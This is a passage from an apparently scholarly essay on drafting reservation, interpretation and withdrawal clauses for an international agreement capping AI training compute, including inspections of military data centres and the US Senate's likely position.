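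Writing the object-and-purpose test into the agreement would change little, and could make matters worse if only a few states take part. If the agreement has no clause on reservations, the Vienna Convention's rule on small treaties could apply, and a single objection would then keep A out. A clause that permits compatible reservations would weaken the case for applying that rule, because it suggests that the negotiators did not need every provision to apply among all of them. The test would be more useful if an opening article named the cap, the declarations and the inspections as parts of the agreement's purpose.

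How well the two-tier ban works depends on where drafters put the details. They would be tempted to put thresholds and definitions in an annex because AI methods change quickly. Scher and colleagues also describe their numbers as guesses that a real agreement might leave out of its main text. A state could then accept the cap in the articles but make a reservation to the figure in the annex. That reservation should fail the object-and-purpose test, but the other parties would have to argue that it does. Drafters can avoid this by barring reservations to those annexes while still letting a technical body update them.

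Under a total ban on reservations, state A must accept every provision or stay out. Letting A join with a reservation to the training cap would be no better than leaving it out. Under the MIRI draft, outsiders would normally be unable to buy AI chips, while sales between parties would have a presumption of approval. With the reservation, A could buy chips as a member and train models as freely as an outsider. Defenders of reservations usually argue that a partial member is better than none. That argument is stronger for a reservation to inspection, since A would still have promised to respect the cap.

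A time-limited opt-out could give A a fixed period to separate its secret networks from the computers that inspectors need to see. The nine years that the mines protocol allowed would be far too long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls threefold each year, and later estimates put the rate higher. Even at the threefold rate, a training run after 18 months could match one that used about five times as much computation at the start. Automated monitoring should therefore continue while A prepares for inspectors.

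A closed list could let each party name up to three military sites where inspectors would stay outside and measure power, heat and network traffic. The INF Treaty is a precedent. Its inspectors could weigh and sometimes X-ray vehicles leaving a missile plant but could not enter it. Restricting the hardware would give more assurance. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. If A wired its listed centres with slow links, and inspectors could check the cables, the chips could still run models for the army but would be poorly suited to large training runs. New training methods could overcome this limit, so the parties would have to review the list regularly. Other states would also want places on the list, but they would have to negotiate for them openly before the agreement was final.

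For an agreement of this kind, the closed list, combined with a ban on all other reservations, is the best of the six options. It addresses A's legitimate interest in military secrecy without letting A exceed the cap.

### Ways round the rule, and clauses to stop them

A state that cannot make a reservation may look for the same result elsewhere. Suppose A joins under a total ban and declares that it understands "computing site" to mean a civilian site. Instead of relying on the Guide's presumption, which helped Britain and the Soviet Union in Latin America, an agreement could set its own rule:

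> A declaration about the meaning of a core obligation has no effect unless the Parties adopt it by consensus as an agreed interpretation, and a Party's silence does not count as acceptance.

A fair criticism is that consensus lets A block the correct reading as well as the wrong one. A majority vote would solve that problem but would let most parties rewrite the obligations of the rest. Consensus is safer because the main purpose is to deny A's declaration any effect. The clause would not cover a government that kept its interpretation private.

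A might instead say nothing on joining and then pass a law that lets its defence minister turn inspectors away. Scher and colleagues cite the American chemical weapons law of 1998 as a precedent for making private industry comply with a treaty, but their draft has no protection against exemptions like those Congress put in that law. One possible clause is:

> Within 30 days of adopting any law or order that affects inspections, each Party shall send its text to the other Parties. No such measure may allow an official to refuse an inspection that this Agreement requires.

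Notice alone would not be enough. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires parties to tell the OPCW what measures they take to implement it, but the United States and India still adopted exemptions. The clause's second sentence would make an exempting law itself a breach, so other parties could complain before anyone used the exemption. Governments would object that military orders are often classified. The clause could let them send a summary, though a summary might omit the exemption that other parties need to know about.

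Disputes over definitions are harder to prevent. A could claim that adapting an existing model is not training, or count its operations in a way that halves the total. The MIRI draft anticipates both moves. It treats fine-tuning as training, sets a lower limit of 10²³ FLOP for further work on models that predate the agreement, and uses whichever of two counting methods gives the higher figure. It also presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. This is much more precise than the test-ban treaty. But Scher and colleagues admit that no bright line separates AI chips from other advanced chips. Their definition of superintelligence, an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, describes something nobody could safely test. The agreement needs a procedure for doubtful cases:

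> If Parties disagree about whether this Agreement covers an activity or a site, the technical body shall decide within 30 days. Until then the Parties shall treat it as covered.

A rival could abuse this clause to interrupt A's lawful work, so negotiators would have to limit the number of requests, as the MIRI draft limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each party's territory. Legislatures might also dislike letting officials decide how far an obligation extends.

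*Treaty-Following AI* suggests that states deploy AI agents designed to refuse instructions that would breach a designated treaty. Such agents could make loopholes harder to exploit, but each would have to apply some reading of "computing site". If A's engineers gave their agents A's reading, the agents would not treat the military centres as a breach. The article therefore considers special rules of interpretation and bodies to settle disputes, which would have to be in place before the agents could help much in this case.

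A could also make a prohibited reservation anyway, and later use it to claim the quick exit that the Guide seems to allow. Drafters could close that exit with a severability clause:

> A reservation that this Agreement prohibits is void. The State that made it remains bound by the whole Agreement and may leave only under the withdrawal article.

Judging by its reply to the Human Rights Committee, the United States would probably argue that no clause can bind it to an obligation it refused. The counterargument is that a state knows about the clause when it ratifies. Without a court, though, neither side could make the other give way. The agreement could instead instruct the depositary to return any ratification that contains a prohibited reservation. The state would then stay outside the agreement until it dropped the reservation, and it would have a strong reason to drop it if outsiders could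 not buy chips.

A reservations clause cannot stop a state from lawfully withdrawing. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that requiring a departing state to give up its chips, as they propose, goes beyond the precedents they found, and that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A government determined to build superintelligence would be unlikely to dismantle its data centres before leaving. A harsh exit rule might also deter states from joining. The draft's commentary mentions chips that stop working unless several parties keep renewing their licences, an approach that would not depend on the departing state's cooperation. A's generals would resist such a device most strongly in military computers.

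### An agreement between two powers

If the United States and China were the only parties, a request by either to exclude its military centres would be only an offer. Reciprocity would be much stronger than in the launcher example, because neither would owe the full obligation to a third country. If one excluded its military centres, the other would do the same, leaving the agreement to cover only civilian computing and both armies free to expand their exempt sites.

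Negotiators would therefore have to write the treatment of military sites into the text rather than leave it to unilateral statements, as the SALT negotiators did with heavy missiles in 1972. The interpretation clause would in effect set up a joint commission like the one that handled SALT disputes. It would have no third member to break a tie, which is a reason to express obligations in numbers wherever possible. The duty to report laws would be easier to carry out than in a larger treaty, since each government would have only one other legal system to watch. A severability clause would add almost nothing, because the agreement would end if either party left.

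MIRI's *Summary* describes smaller steps, such as secure communication channels, advance notice of major training runs and joint tests of verification, followed by a bilateral agreement that other nations join later. These steps could partly replace an opt-out, since the two governments could add military sites once they trusted the verification methods. But Scher and colleagues warn that verification becomes harder as AI advances, which is a disadvantage of a long preparatory period.

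The draft's lack of a reservations clause would begin to matter when a third state joined. Under Article 20(3) of the Vienna Convention, an international organisation's competent body must accept any reservation to the treaty that creates the organisation, unless the treaty provides otherwise. If the coalition counted as an organisation, that body would probably be the Executive Council, because it amends the agreement. Washington and Beijing could then each veto reservations by the other's allies, or trade exemptions for their own. A ban on reservations would prevent this, but later parties might resent it while the founders kept their vetoes over inspections.

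### An agreement among many states

If the members of a large agreement vote by majority, no single government can veto an interpretation or an inspection. The 15-seat council in the version proposed in *If Anyone Builds It* also needs a two-thirds majority to authorise special exceptions, such as training runs for medical technology. Negotiators could require the same majority for later additions to a closed list of military sites, so that a powerful state could not obtain a private exemption from a friendly official.

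The same draft has a weakness similar to the twelve-month rule on reservations. If its agency does not respond to a declared training run within 30 days, the run counts as approved, although the agency may extend the period. A state could submit many declarations at once and hope the agency misses one. The two-power version avoids this by requiring written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

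Majority voting might also keep the states that a many-party agreement needs most from joining. Scher and colleagues expect major powers to join only if the agreement serves their security and economic interests, and neither the United States nor China is likely to let a majority of other governments send inspectors into its military data centres. A closed list would reduce this problem, because the major powers would know before joining what inspectors could do at the listed sites. They would still have to accept surprise inspections elsewhere. If they refused, negotiators would have to choose between giving them a veto and proceeding without them, and an AI agreement without the two leading AI powers would be much less useful than a landmine treaty without the largest users of mines.

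### What the Senate's position would mean

A two-power agreement would not need a no-reservations clause, so the Senate's advice against such clauses, in condition 17 of its 1997 resolution, would not affect it. If the Senate attached a reservation, China could accept it, refuse it or ask for something in return.

A two-power agreement on MIRI's model would cause other difficulties in the Senate. The President's representative on the Executive Council could agree to an amendment without the Senate, which insisted on seeing amendments to the Chemical Weapons Convention. An agreed interpretation could also conflict with the interpretation condition that the Senate first attached to the INF Treaty. Senators would probably accept fast changes to technical figures within stated limits more readily than an open power to redefine the obligations, but those limits would slow the agreement's response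 to new training methods.

Condition 25 concerns limits on American forces, so the Senate would probably insist on a treaty for a cap on military AI training runs, but perhaps not for a cap on commercial companies alone. An administration without a two-thirds majority in the Senate would therefore have a reason to leave out military data centres, so that it could seek simple majorities in both houses. That exclusion would remove the computers that other governments fear most from the agreement.

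An agreement with many parties would need a no-reservations clause. Negotiators should therefore discuss the closed list with senators before signing, while other governments can still reject an entry. The United States signed the Council of Europe's convention in September 2024 despite its strict clause on reservations, but senators would find an agreement covering military data centres much harder to accept. Congress could still pass a law like section 307 after ratification, so for the United States the clause on implementing law would probably matter more than the ban on reservations.
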